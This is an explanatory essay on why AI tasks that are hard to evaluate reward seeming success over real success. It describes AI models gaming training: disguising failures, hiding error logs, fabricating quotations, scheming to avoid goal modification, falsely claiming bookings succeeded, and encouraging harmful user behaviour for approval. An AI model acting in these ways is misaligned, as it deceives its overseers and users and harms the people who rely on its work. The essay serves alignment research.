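# Hard-to-evaluate tasks and the reward advantage of seeming to succeed

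## What makes a task hard to evaluate, and what is training gaming?

AI developers first train a neural network to predict text from a very large collection. They then shape what the model does with that knowledge, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well when the scores are accurate. But accurate scores are hard to get for much of the work people would like to hand to AI, including research, strategic advice and software projects that run for days. A person or program looking at the result often cannot tell success from a convincing appearance of it, so a model can get a higher score by producing the appearance.

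### How reward changes a model

Suppose a company is training a model to repair faulty software. Given a description of a fault, the model writes sixteen different repairs. A grader then gives each repair a numerical score, which serves as the reward. The grader could be a program that runs tests on the code, or a person or another AI model that reads it. The training algorithm then slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the better-scoring repairs more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so. Over many thousands of rounds, each with a new fault, this strengthens habits that tended to go with high scores and weakens those that tended to go with low ones.

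*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a study of whether models might feign good behaviour during training, breaks the scoring into parts. Something collects information about what the model did, an evaluation turns that information into a reward, a computer stores the reward, and the update to the weights uses the stored number. These parts normally vary together, but they may not match what actually happened. If the camera watching a coffee-making robot shows a full cup, the robot gets its reward whether the cup holds coffee or muddy water.

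The developers' intentions affect this process only through the score. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a small game in which models had to answer questions and then report whether their own answers were correct. Occasional audits checked the reports. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to claim that they were right whether or not they were. The researchers designed the game to invite this, so it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere. But it does show that training can produce false reports that nobody wanted, as long as those reports score well. The intended behaviour, meaning what the developers want the model to do, would have included admitting the wrong answers.

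### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Whether false reports score well depends heavily on the task. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed in a 2024 essay that tasks lie on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on this distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

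In the conference talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) gave examples of questions without "one crisp, correct answer", such as which of two replies is less offensive, whether a statement is true, and whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long series of actions. Leike held that these questions have true answers, but that the person supervising the model usually has no access to them. At the time, Leike thought most such questions were still easy enough that a company could pay people to answer them, but expected that to change.

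Fuzziness alone does little harm. Nobody can write down the exact rule that makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, and yet almost anyone can look at one and say whether there is a bus in it. A developer who pays people to label such photographs gets good labels and can train on them. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same class, since readers give a fairly reliable signal about it and models have accordingly become good at it. (Writing may be a less clean case than it sounds. It is much easier to judge whether an essay reads well than whether its argument is sound.)

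Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks on which human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. A grader's score can be written as *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the real quality of the work, *b* is an error that all the graders share, and *e* is an error peculiar to one grader on one occasion. Averaging over many graders shrinks *e* towards zero but leaves *b* unchanged. If *b* were the same for every output, it would not affect their ranking. But if nearly all graders overrate tidy, confident reports and underrate reports that admit a failed step, *b* is large and positive for the first kind and negative for the second, and the model learns this bias however many graders there are. Training then favours work that looks better than it is, and so pushes the model towards a larger appearance–substance gap, the difference between how good the work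 looks and how good it is.

Experts can share an error of this kind for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, and abandoned it only because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct the error because they could keep testing and revising their theories. Researchers correct errors less well in fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology. A grader who must score a piece of research immediately can't rely on later experiments or wait years for errors to be corrected.

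### Where the difficulty comes from

Several quite different things can make a grader's judgement go wrong, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest reason a task can be hard to evaluate is that the evaluator lacks expertise. A layperson may find a fluent but wrong proof in number theory as persuasive as a correct one, while a specialist would spot the error. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks of this sort for experiments, because the specialist's verdict can serve as ground truth for measuring the non-specialist's judgment. In training, the remedy is to hire the specialist, but Leike points out that at some point there will be nobody left to hire who knows more than the model.

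A grader may also know enough to judge the work but have too little time. In one experiment that Leike described, people judged whether a model's solutions to grade-school math problems were right. Because the problems were easy, the researchers gave people only 45 seconds per solution. As the researchers trained the model only to get the answers right, people became worse at telling its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. AI agents make the time shortage worse because they can produce far more work than people do, which puts reviewers under pressure to get through it quickly.

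A task is also hard to evaluate when the grader cannot see some of the agent's actions. An agent that works on a project for a day may run thousands of commands and finish with a two-page summary. If it skipped the hardest test and the summary leaves this out, a grader who reads only the summary has no reason to object. Even with the full record, the answer to Leike's question about whether a long run of actions harmed anyone may depend on consequences outside the record.

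Some tasks are hard to evaluate because their results arrive years after the work is graded. It may take five years to learn whether a plan for entering a new market was good, and if the company never followed the plan, nobody may ever know. The problem is worse in AI safety research. The result that matters is whether a model does harm once people rely on it, and nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the stand-ins show. Bowkis and colleagues regard this judgement as one of the most important hard-to-supervise tasks in the field.

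Finally, there may be no agreed standard to grade against. Leike says the question of what makes alignment research good is really difficult. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the extreme case, in which experts often disagree, programs cannot check the work, the work may be conceptually confusing, and checking it may not be much easier than doing it.

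That last condition bears on a disagreement about whether evaluation is easier than generation. Much of the hope for human grading rests on the idea that it is. A bug in a program, for example, may take a week to find and a minute to confirm once somebody points to the line. Leike holds that evaluation is easier in alignment research in particular, while Greenblatt's description implies that the difference is small for some tasks. Both could be right about different parts of the same job, since confirming a bug in an experiment's code is very different from deciding whether the experiment was worth running.

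Research, strategy and long agentic work each combine several of these difficulties. In research, the code is often crisp, but choosing the question and interpreting the results are not, and few people know enough to judge either. Strategy is hard to evaluate mainly because results come late and there is no standard to compare them with. Long agentic work is hard to grade mainly because there is so much of it and some actions are hidden. It is also less crisp than it appears. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent probes another model for bad behaviour. The job looks technical and well defined, but the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test situation, how to interpret what happened and how to present it. Test-makers tend to leave out work that requires such decisions. According to *benchmarking real work*,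 a 2026 LessWrong forum post, collections of test tasks such as HCAST, which measures AI agents, contain too few fuzzy tasks and may therefore overstate what models can do on long projects.

### Training gaming and its kinds

A model can sometimes get high reward by exploiting errors in the grading, without doing the task as intended. This is usually called reward hacking. The term covers crude tricks, such as altering the tests that a program must pass, and subtler ones. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, includes sycophancy among these, the habit of telling users what they like to hear.

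Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, while training gaming means aiming for whatever the training process rewards, whether or not the developers intended it. Either can occur without the other. The models in IBM's game may have had no notion of reward, only a strengthened habit of saying "correct". And a model that games its training will do excellent, honest work wherever the grader is accurate, because that earns the reward.

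Carlsmith says that training gaming requires a model to understand the process that is training it and to explicitly aim to do well as measured by some part of that process. He compares such a model to an engineer at a widget factory who works for good performance reviews and cares about making good widgets only to the extent that the reviews depend on them.

The engineer might care about good reviews for their own sake. Carlsmith calls a model like this a terminal training-gamer, or a reward-on-the-episode seeker, where an episode is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to attend to the consequences of its actions. Another engineer might want good reviews in order to get a raise and buy a nicer house. A model like this games its training as a means to another goal. If that goal is power later on, for itself or for other AIs, Carlsmith calls the model a schemer. In the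 best-known version of the story, the schemer performs well so that training won't change its goals, and it can pursue them once it is no longer at risk of being modified.

A schemer and a model that cares only about reward on the present task can look identical during training, but they differ in what they will do for a reward. The schemer has strong reason to hide its motives. The other model is indifferent to what happens next year, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* observes that it might even admit its motives if the developers rewarded it for doing so.

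Carlsmith also describes models that don't game training. A "training saint" pursues the thing that earns the reward, such as gold coins in a game where coins score points. Other models pursue a different goal, such as curiosity, that happened to go along with reward in training. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward actions more likely, but this alone does not settle which of these models a given training run will produce, or what that model wants, if it wants anything. Carlsmith still thinks it natural to take the reward-seeking hypothesis seriously, because a goal close to reward leads to high-reward behaviour almost everywhere, whereas a goal like curiosity will eventually lead the model away from reward, and training will then penalise it. Greenblatt interprets the behaviour of models in early 2026 as a looser mix of drives and habits that did well in training and that mostly add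 up to seeking apparent success.

### The case for removing the reward advantage

The reward advantage is the expected reward of gaming minus the expected reward of intended behaviour on the same tasks. It depends on factors such as how often gaming fools the grader and how hard it is to succeed honestly. Training strengthens whatever in the model leads to gaming when the advantage is positive, and works against gaming when the advantage is negative because graders catch and penalize it.

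Seeming to succeed can have a reward advantage even on very ordinary questions. Carlsmith borrows an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which someone asks a model whether it wants to help humans. The model could cheerfully say yes, or it could give a long, awkward answer saying that it wants various things in some sense, that many of them do not help humans, and that it cannot explain all of its decisions in words. Human raters would plausibly prefer the first answer even if the second were true, so a model that answered honestly would lose reward. Carlsmith advises, "if you want honest AIs, don't reward them for lying."

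If gaming earned no extra reward, training would be less likely to produce models that game. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* argues that training which produces reward hacking is also more likely to produce training gaming, including the power-seeking kind. Its remedies include better reward signals and fewer opportunities to cheat, for instance by not letting a model edit the test cases. Redwood Research likewise treats preventing such motives as the first line of defence. It thinks this will probably require careful oversight during reinforcement learning, but concedes that no training signal will match the developers' intent perfectly.

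Under the proposal, a model would have "less reason" to game training, which is a weaker claim than "no reason". If the reward advantage of gaming is zero, an honest model and a gamer get the same reward, so training favors neither. Which one emerges then depends on other things, such as the model's dispositions before reinforcement learning began. A schemer can also get full marks from a perfect grader by doing the work well, so accurate grading does not by itself rule out scheming. Still, training that neither rewards nor penalizes gaming is plainly better than training that rewards it, and the model's work also improves.

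Hard-to-evaluate tasks are the proposal's most stubborn obstacle. On a crisp task, developers can fix a hole in the grading once they notice it. If the model has been editing the tests, for example, they lock the test files and the trick stops working. On a hard-to-supervise task, the fault lies in the same human judgement that developers would need to find it. Training on approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the remaining mistakes concentrate where review is weakest. In April 2026, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, gave about a 70% chance that the overselling and cheating seen in current models would be greatly reduced within a year on work of comparable difficulty, but still thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks that are very difficult to check.

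Leike is more hopeful, even though the grading problem remains unsolved. *Alignment is not solved*, a later essay by Leike, reports that Anthropic's researchers on scalable oversight, the methods meant to let weaker supervisors grade stronger models correctly, spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. Leike hopes developers can avoid many of these tasks by finding parts of alignment research where progress is measurable and letting AI researchers work on improving the measurements. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that somebody still has to judge whether a better measurement means a safer model, which is itself a hard-to-supervise task.

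## When does looking successful earn more reward than succeeding?

Whether a model gets more reward by disguising its failures depends on how often it fails and how its grader treats those failures. It gains nothing if it never fails or if the grader always detects the disguise. Most cases fall between these extremes, and simple algebra shows how large the reward advantage is in them.

### Four probabilities

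Suppose a company trains an AI model on research tasks that the model either completes or fails. The grader gives a reward of 1 for work it accepts and 0 for work it rejects. The model succeeds with probability *s*. The grader accepts a real success with probability *a*, a plainly reported failure with probability *d*, and a failure presented as a success with probability *c*.

A model that behaves as intended reports its failures, so its expected reward is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*d*. A gaming model does the same work but disguises its failures, so it expects *sa* + (1 − *s*)*c*. Real successes earn the same either way, so they cancel when one subtracts the first expression from the second:

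reward advantage = (1 − *s*)(*c* − *d*)

Let *s* = 0.4, *a* = 0.9, *d* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5. The honest model earns 0.36 from its successes and 0.06 from its failures, for a total of 0.42. The gaming model earns 0.36 from its successes and 0.30 from its failures, for a total of 0.66. Its advantage is 0.24, which is more than half the honest model's total. The advantage comes entirely from failures, so it doesn't depend on *a*, and a grader that is excellent at recognising good work can still reward gaming.

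On an easier task, where *s* = 0.9 and the grader is the same, the advantage falls to 0.04. Disguising any one failure pays as well as before, since it still raises the chance of acceptance from 10% to 50%, but there are far fewer failures to disguise. Gaming therefore pays most on tasks near or beyond the limit of a model's ability, which fits the cheating that people have observed in current models on hard tasks. Better models need not shrink the advantage, because people tend to give better models harder work. (There is probably a limit at the other end. If a task is so hard that nobody expects a solution, a claim of success invites scrutiny and *c* falls.)

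The calculation assumes that the model knows when it has failed. Suppose instead that an honest model notices only half its failures. It presents the rest as successes in good faith, and these pass as often as disguised failures do. The advantage then halves, to 0.12. But when the honest model catches and reports a failure, its expected reward for that task falls from 0.5 to 0.1, unless it can repair the work. Training can therefore discourage a model from checking its own work, even if the model never learns to lie.

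Developers can remove the advantage by lowering *c* or raising *d*. Better graders lower *c*, and later audits that penalise disguised failures effectively lower it too. Raising *d* means rewarding models for admitting failure, which weakens the incentive to succeed. If the grader accepts plainly reported failures half the time, the advantage disappears, but a real success then earns only 0.4 more than an admitted failure, down from 0.8. A model that gives up immediately and admits it would earn 0.5.

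### When effort moves into polish

So far the gaming model has put as much effort into the task as the honest one. It could instead shift some of that effort to making the result look good. Suppose this cuts its real success rate to 0.2 and raises the acceptance rate of its disguised failures to 0.6. Its expected reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, the same as before.

| Behaviour | Real success | Expected reward | Share of accepted success claims that are true |
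|---|---|---|---|
| Reports failures | 40% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Disguises failures | 40% | 0.66 | 55% |
| Disguises failures and moves effort into polish | 20% | 0.66 | 27% |

Real success has halved, but a developer watching only the reward would see no change. The reward stays the same because real success adds less to it when the model games the grader. Each extra percentage point of real success adds *a* − *d* = 0.8 of a point of reward for the honest model, but only *a* − *c* = 0.4 for the gaming model, since the grader would have accepted half of its failures anyway. If polish had raised *c* to 0.65, training would have favoured the less competent model.

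Economists worked out the logic of this shift for human employees decades ago. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes argue that teachers will drill the skills on the test at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Some teachers may also cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite one in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating.

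Holmstrom and Milgrom analyzed the case of a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and without any care the job is worthless. They proved that the best contract in this case pays a fixed fee, with no bonus for punctuality. A bonus would pay the contractor only for time spent on speed, so the contractor would spend no time on care. With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer one to the other and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes.

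The proof assumes that an hour of either activity takes the contractor the same effort, that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that pay is a linear function of measured performance. The first assumption matters a great deal, because if doing the measured activity makes the unmeasured one easier, the best bonus is larger under Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula. The same could hold in AI research, where getting an experiment's code to run may make it easier for a model to interpret the results.

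The remedy applies less well to AI than the diagnosis does. A contractor on a fixed fee brings habits and some pride in the work. If a developer gives a model the same reward whatever it does, training on that task teaches it nothing, and it keeps the dispositions it already had. The nearest equivalent to a fixed fee is therefore to leave badly measured tasks out of reinforcement learning and hope that the model learned good habits elsewhere.

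*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economists' argument to AI training. In its model, an AI divides a limited budget of effort among many qualities of its work, and the grader scores only some of them. If the grading influences the AI's behaviour at all, the AI puts too little effort into the unscored qualities.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because an agent can go wrong in using each tool and in combining any two of them. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools give 10 + 45 = 55 things to check, and forty tools give 40 + 780 = 820. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 91% of them with ten tools and 24% with forty. The counting is fair, but it probably overstates the difficulty because it assumes each thing needs its own check, whereas running a finished program can test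 hundreds of tool interactions at once. The argument is more convincing for work that has no such final test.

### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

A gamer can't exploit most of the mistakes graders make. For example, a grader might always know whether the work succeeded but record the wrong verdict 20% of the time, at random. This grader accepts 80% of real successes and 20% of failures, disguised or not. Since *c* equals *d*, the reward advantage is zero.

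Reversing any grader's verdicts at random with probability *f* multiplies *c* − *d* by 1 − 2*f*. In the main example, a 20% reversal rate cuts the advantage from 0.24 to 0.144. It reduces the extra reward for real success by the same factor, so random noise slows learning to succeed as well as learning to look successful.

A grader's error gives gaming an advantage when it depends on something the model controls. If a grader is biased towards confident reports, the model can trigger that bias every time by sounding confident. A grader who is careless on Friday afternoons also lets bad work through, but the model does not choose when its work arrives.

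Random grading mistakes can also become consistent errors that a model can exploit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model then grades attempts in place of people. If labellers happen to pick the wrong answer in a few comparisons, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature that the wrong answers shared. It then repeats the labellers' mistake whenever that feature appears.

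### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A model can reliably cause errors in evaluation when some of its actions are hidden from the evaluator. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the person giving feedback sees only some of what the AI did. The person judges the work by its expected value, given their beliefs about what probably happened. Training then favours the policy (the rule by which the AI chooses its actions) with the highest apparent value, which may not have the highest true value.

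Lang and colleagues define two errors. On any run of actions, the overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which true value exceeds apparent value, or again zero. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, which in their main result is the one that is truly best:

- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher average apparent value.
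- A policy shows **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but a lower average true value.

Disguising failures is deceptive inflation. The definition depends only on the evaluator's errors and the apparent value, so it applies whether or not the AI intends to mislead anyone. For overjustification, Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the whole hour on it, so the adviser is better informed but the research suffers.

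Their central theorem is that if the best-looking policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not the best-looking, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because a policy's average apparent value minus its average true value equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. Going from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference between them grows, which can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

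The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes unlimited comparisons by one evaluator with fixed preferences, who chooses the better-looking option more often when the difference seems larger. Real evaluators are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues consider their assumption about how people choose optimistic.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then a software package called CUDA, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation works, the log looks the same with or without the command, so hiding errors changes only how failures look, as disguise does in the four-probability model. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. If the evaluator thinks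 hiding is unlikely enough, the policy that looks best to the evaluator is to hide errors. Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious the evaluator would have to be to prevent this, and their simulated agents switched behaviour at exactly the predicted level of suspicion.

But making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem. In a companion example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. An evaluator who distrusts silence pushes the agent to prove it did the work with long, cluttered logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Apparent and true value would match if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. They also tried building the evaluator's limited view into the learning process. This produced the policy with the highest true value in three of four small tests,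 one by luck, but it requires knowing what the evaluator believes on seeing each log.

### Is any imperfect reward safe to optimise?

Every practical reward leaves something out, so a developer might hope to find one whose omissions do no harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines such a reward. It compares a proxy reward, which training uses, with the true reward, which measures what the developers want. The proxy is hackable if some policy has higher expected proxy reward than another but lower expected true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable, and increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward.

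The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose at random which rooms to clean.

That guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, which earns a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.6 each. Another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, which earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. The proxy reward is therefore higher for the worse policy.

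Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. For the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. For a finite set of policies that behave differently from one another, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the reward at each step depends only on what happens at that step. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the first result seems more relevant to them.

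The theorem is less damning than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if it misranks any two policies, even ones that training would never produce. A robot that fully optimises the proxy for attic and bedroom will clean both rooms, which is a decent result. As Skalse and colleagues put it, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking." The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show how far a developer can optimise a given proxy before the results get worse.

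### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised answers against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

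The gold score first rose with the proxy score, then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed the curve *x*(α − β*x*), where *x* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at *x* = α/(2β), and beyond *x* = α/β the answers are worse than unoptimised ones. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores.

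Simple noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues considered a proxy score that equals true quality plus an independent random error, where quality follows a bell curve and the error either does too or stays within narrow bounds. Choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for lucky errors. If quality and error vary equally, each extra point of score adds half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall. They mainly attribute the fall to how the proxy scores unfamiliar answers. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when optimisation produces answers far longer than any it has seen.

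In the four-probability model, *c* can rise during training as the model being trained finds more of the grader's weaknesses. Periodically training a new reward model on fresh comparisons should help, since it makes the unfamiliar answers familiar. Gao and colleagues estimate, under some simplifying assumptions, that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of retraining rounds.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments used as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

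More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by a factor of only about 1.4. It also implies that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows.

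Aouad and colleagues also reversed about a third of the labels at random, mostly in comparisons between answers of similar quality, and the best score still grew in much the same way. This fits the argument that random errors contribute little to gaming, although the researchers selected among answers from a fixed model rather than training a model by reinforcement learning.

In theory, optimising an imperfect reward can have much worse consequences than a falling score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and finds the best strategy for a fixed, imperfect reward based only on outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions the result is catastrophic unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour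 is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives good results. Current training doesn't produce anything close to a perfect optimiser, and developers change rewards when they see them fail, so the proof is better read as a warning about where stronger optimisation of a fixed reward leads than as a forecast.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the gold model's scores were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out another source of error: labellers sometimes choose what only appears to be right. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Training on more comparisons makes a reward model copy its labellers more closely, including their mistakes. If labellers accept half of all disguised failures, a perfect copy also accepts half, and *c* stays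 at 0.5 however much data the developers collect.

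## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead their evaluators?

To test whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead people, researchers need tasks with known answers, so they can check whether the answers evaluators approve are correct. Several teams have run such tests since 2024, all with small models, and most used other models in place of people for at least part of the work. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction of training's effect than of its size in commercial systems.

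### An experiment with real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension collection with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, it had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The other wrote programs for problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

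The rewards during training were automated. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. A general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and a task-specific one had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such questions. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests. This resembled how evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs, using only two or three simple tests of their own. The two-test reward also matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's.

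Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
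|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it directly measures *c*, the chance that a grader accepts a failure presented as a success. Training raised *c* by 18 to 24 points.

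The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests. But the programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the APPS tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test. On the reading questions, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. It supported one wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

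When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true verdicts instead, correctness went up and false acceptances rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, and the results don't show that the models meant to. The researchers tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage its programs, but it did little better than chance on the models trained for approval. Perhaps these models had learned persuasive habits without any internal activity resembling deliberate sabotage, although a detector can also fail for more ordinary reasons.

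### The missing stories

The reading-comprehension half of this evidence is much weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the model being trained had seen only about the first 480 tokens of each story. In about 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened story did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models had seen only the question, the two answers and the argument, and none of the story.

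The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and its grader couldn't have recognised one. Arguing more persuasively was therefore almost the only way to earn a higher reward. Even before reinforcement learning, the model picked answer B 88.5% of the time. When the re-examiners ran the original code themselves, the trained models gave the same letter almost every time, whatever the question.

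Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three experiments, which used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and its grader, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B because the old model could not read texts that long, and had the model reason before it answered. Correctness climbed above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The original result therefore depended on the older model, the prompts or both, as well as the missing text.

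The correction involved no human evaluators, so it shows that training can improve correctness when the model has the story, but not whether people would have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing than before. The re-examiners, who had little computing power, did not rerun the other two experiments. In the programming experiment, the original setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The re-examiners would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger half of the original study, though it rests on ten evaluators and barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

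Wen and colleagues reply that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argue that a hurried person can't check a long article either, and that many companies cut texts short because they lack the computing power to train on long ones. They still call the deception unintended because they never prompted or explicitly rewarded it. Chandna and colleagues respond that the paper mentions none of these choices, which makes them look like bugs, and that no competent developer would train a model on questions it cannot answer.

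They are right about ordinary training. But the hardest work people want to give AI tends to be work that the model can't do and the grader can't check. The original experiment is reasonable evidence about that kind of work, though it is poor evidence about reading comprehension. The corrected experiment is more encouraging, because a model that could learn the task raised its reward by succeeding more often.

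Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. But they question how much of it occurs when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

### When only a few users can be manipulated

The difference between users and annotators matters because a model often has a lot of information about the user it is talking to. Carroll had earlier co-led a study of this problem, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. All the users were simulated, mostly by another copy of the same model.

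In one setting, the model had to book a table or a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information. At other times it ignored the error and kept asking for details, or tried to talk the user out of going. In a setting modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or turn violent, because those users rewarded encouragement.

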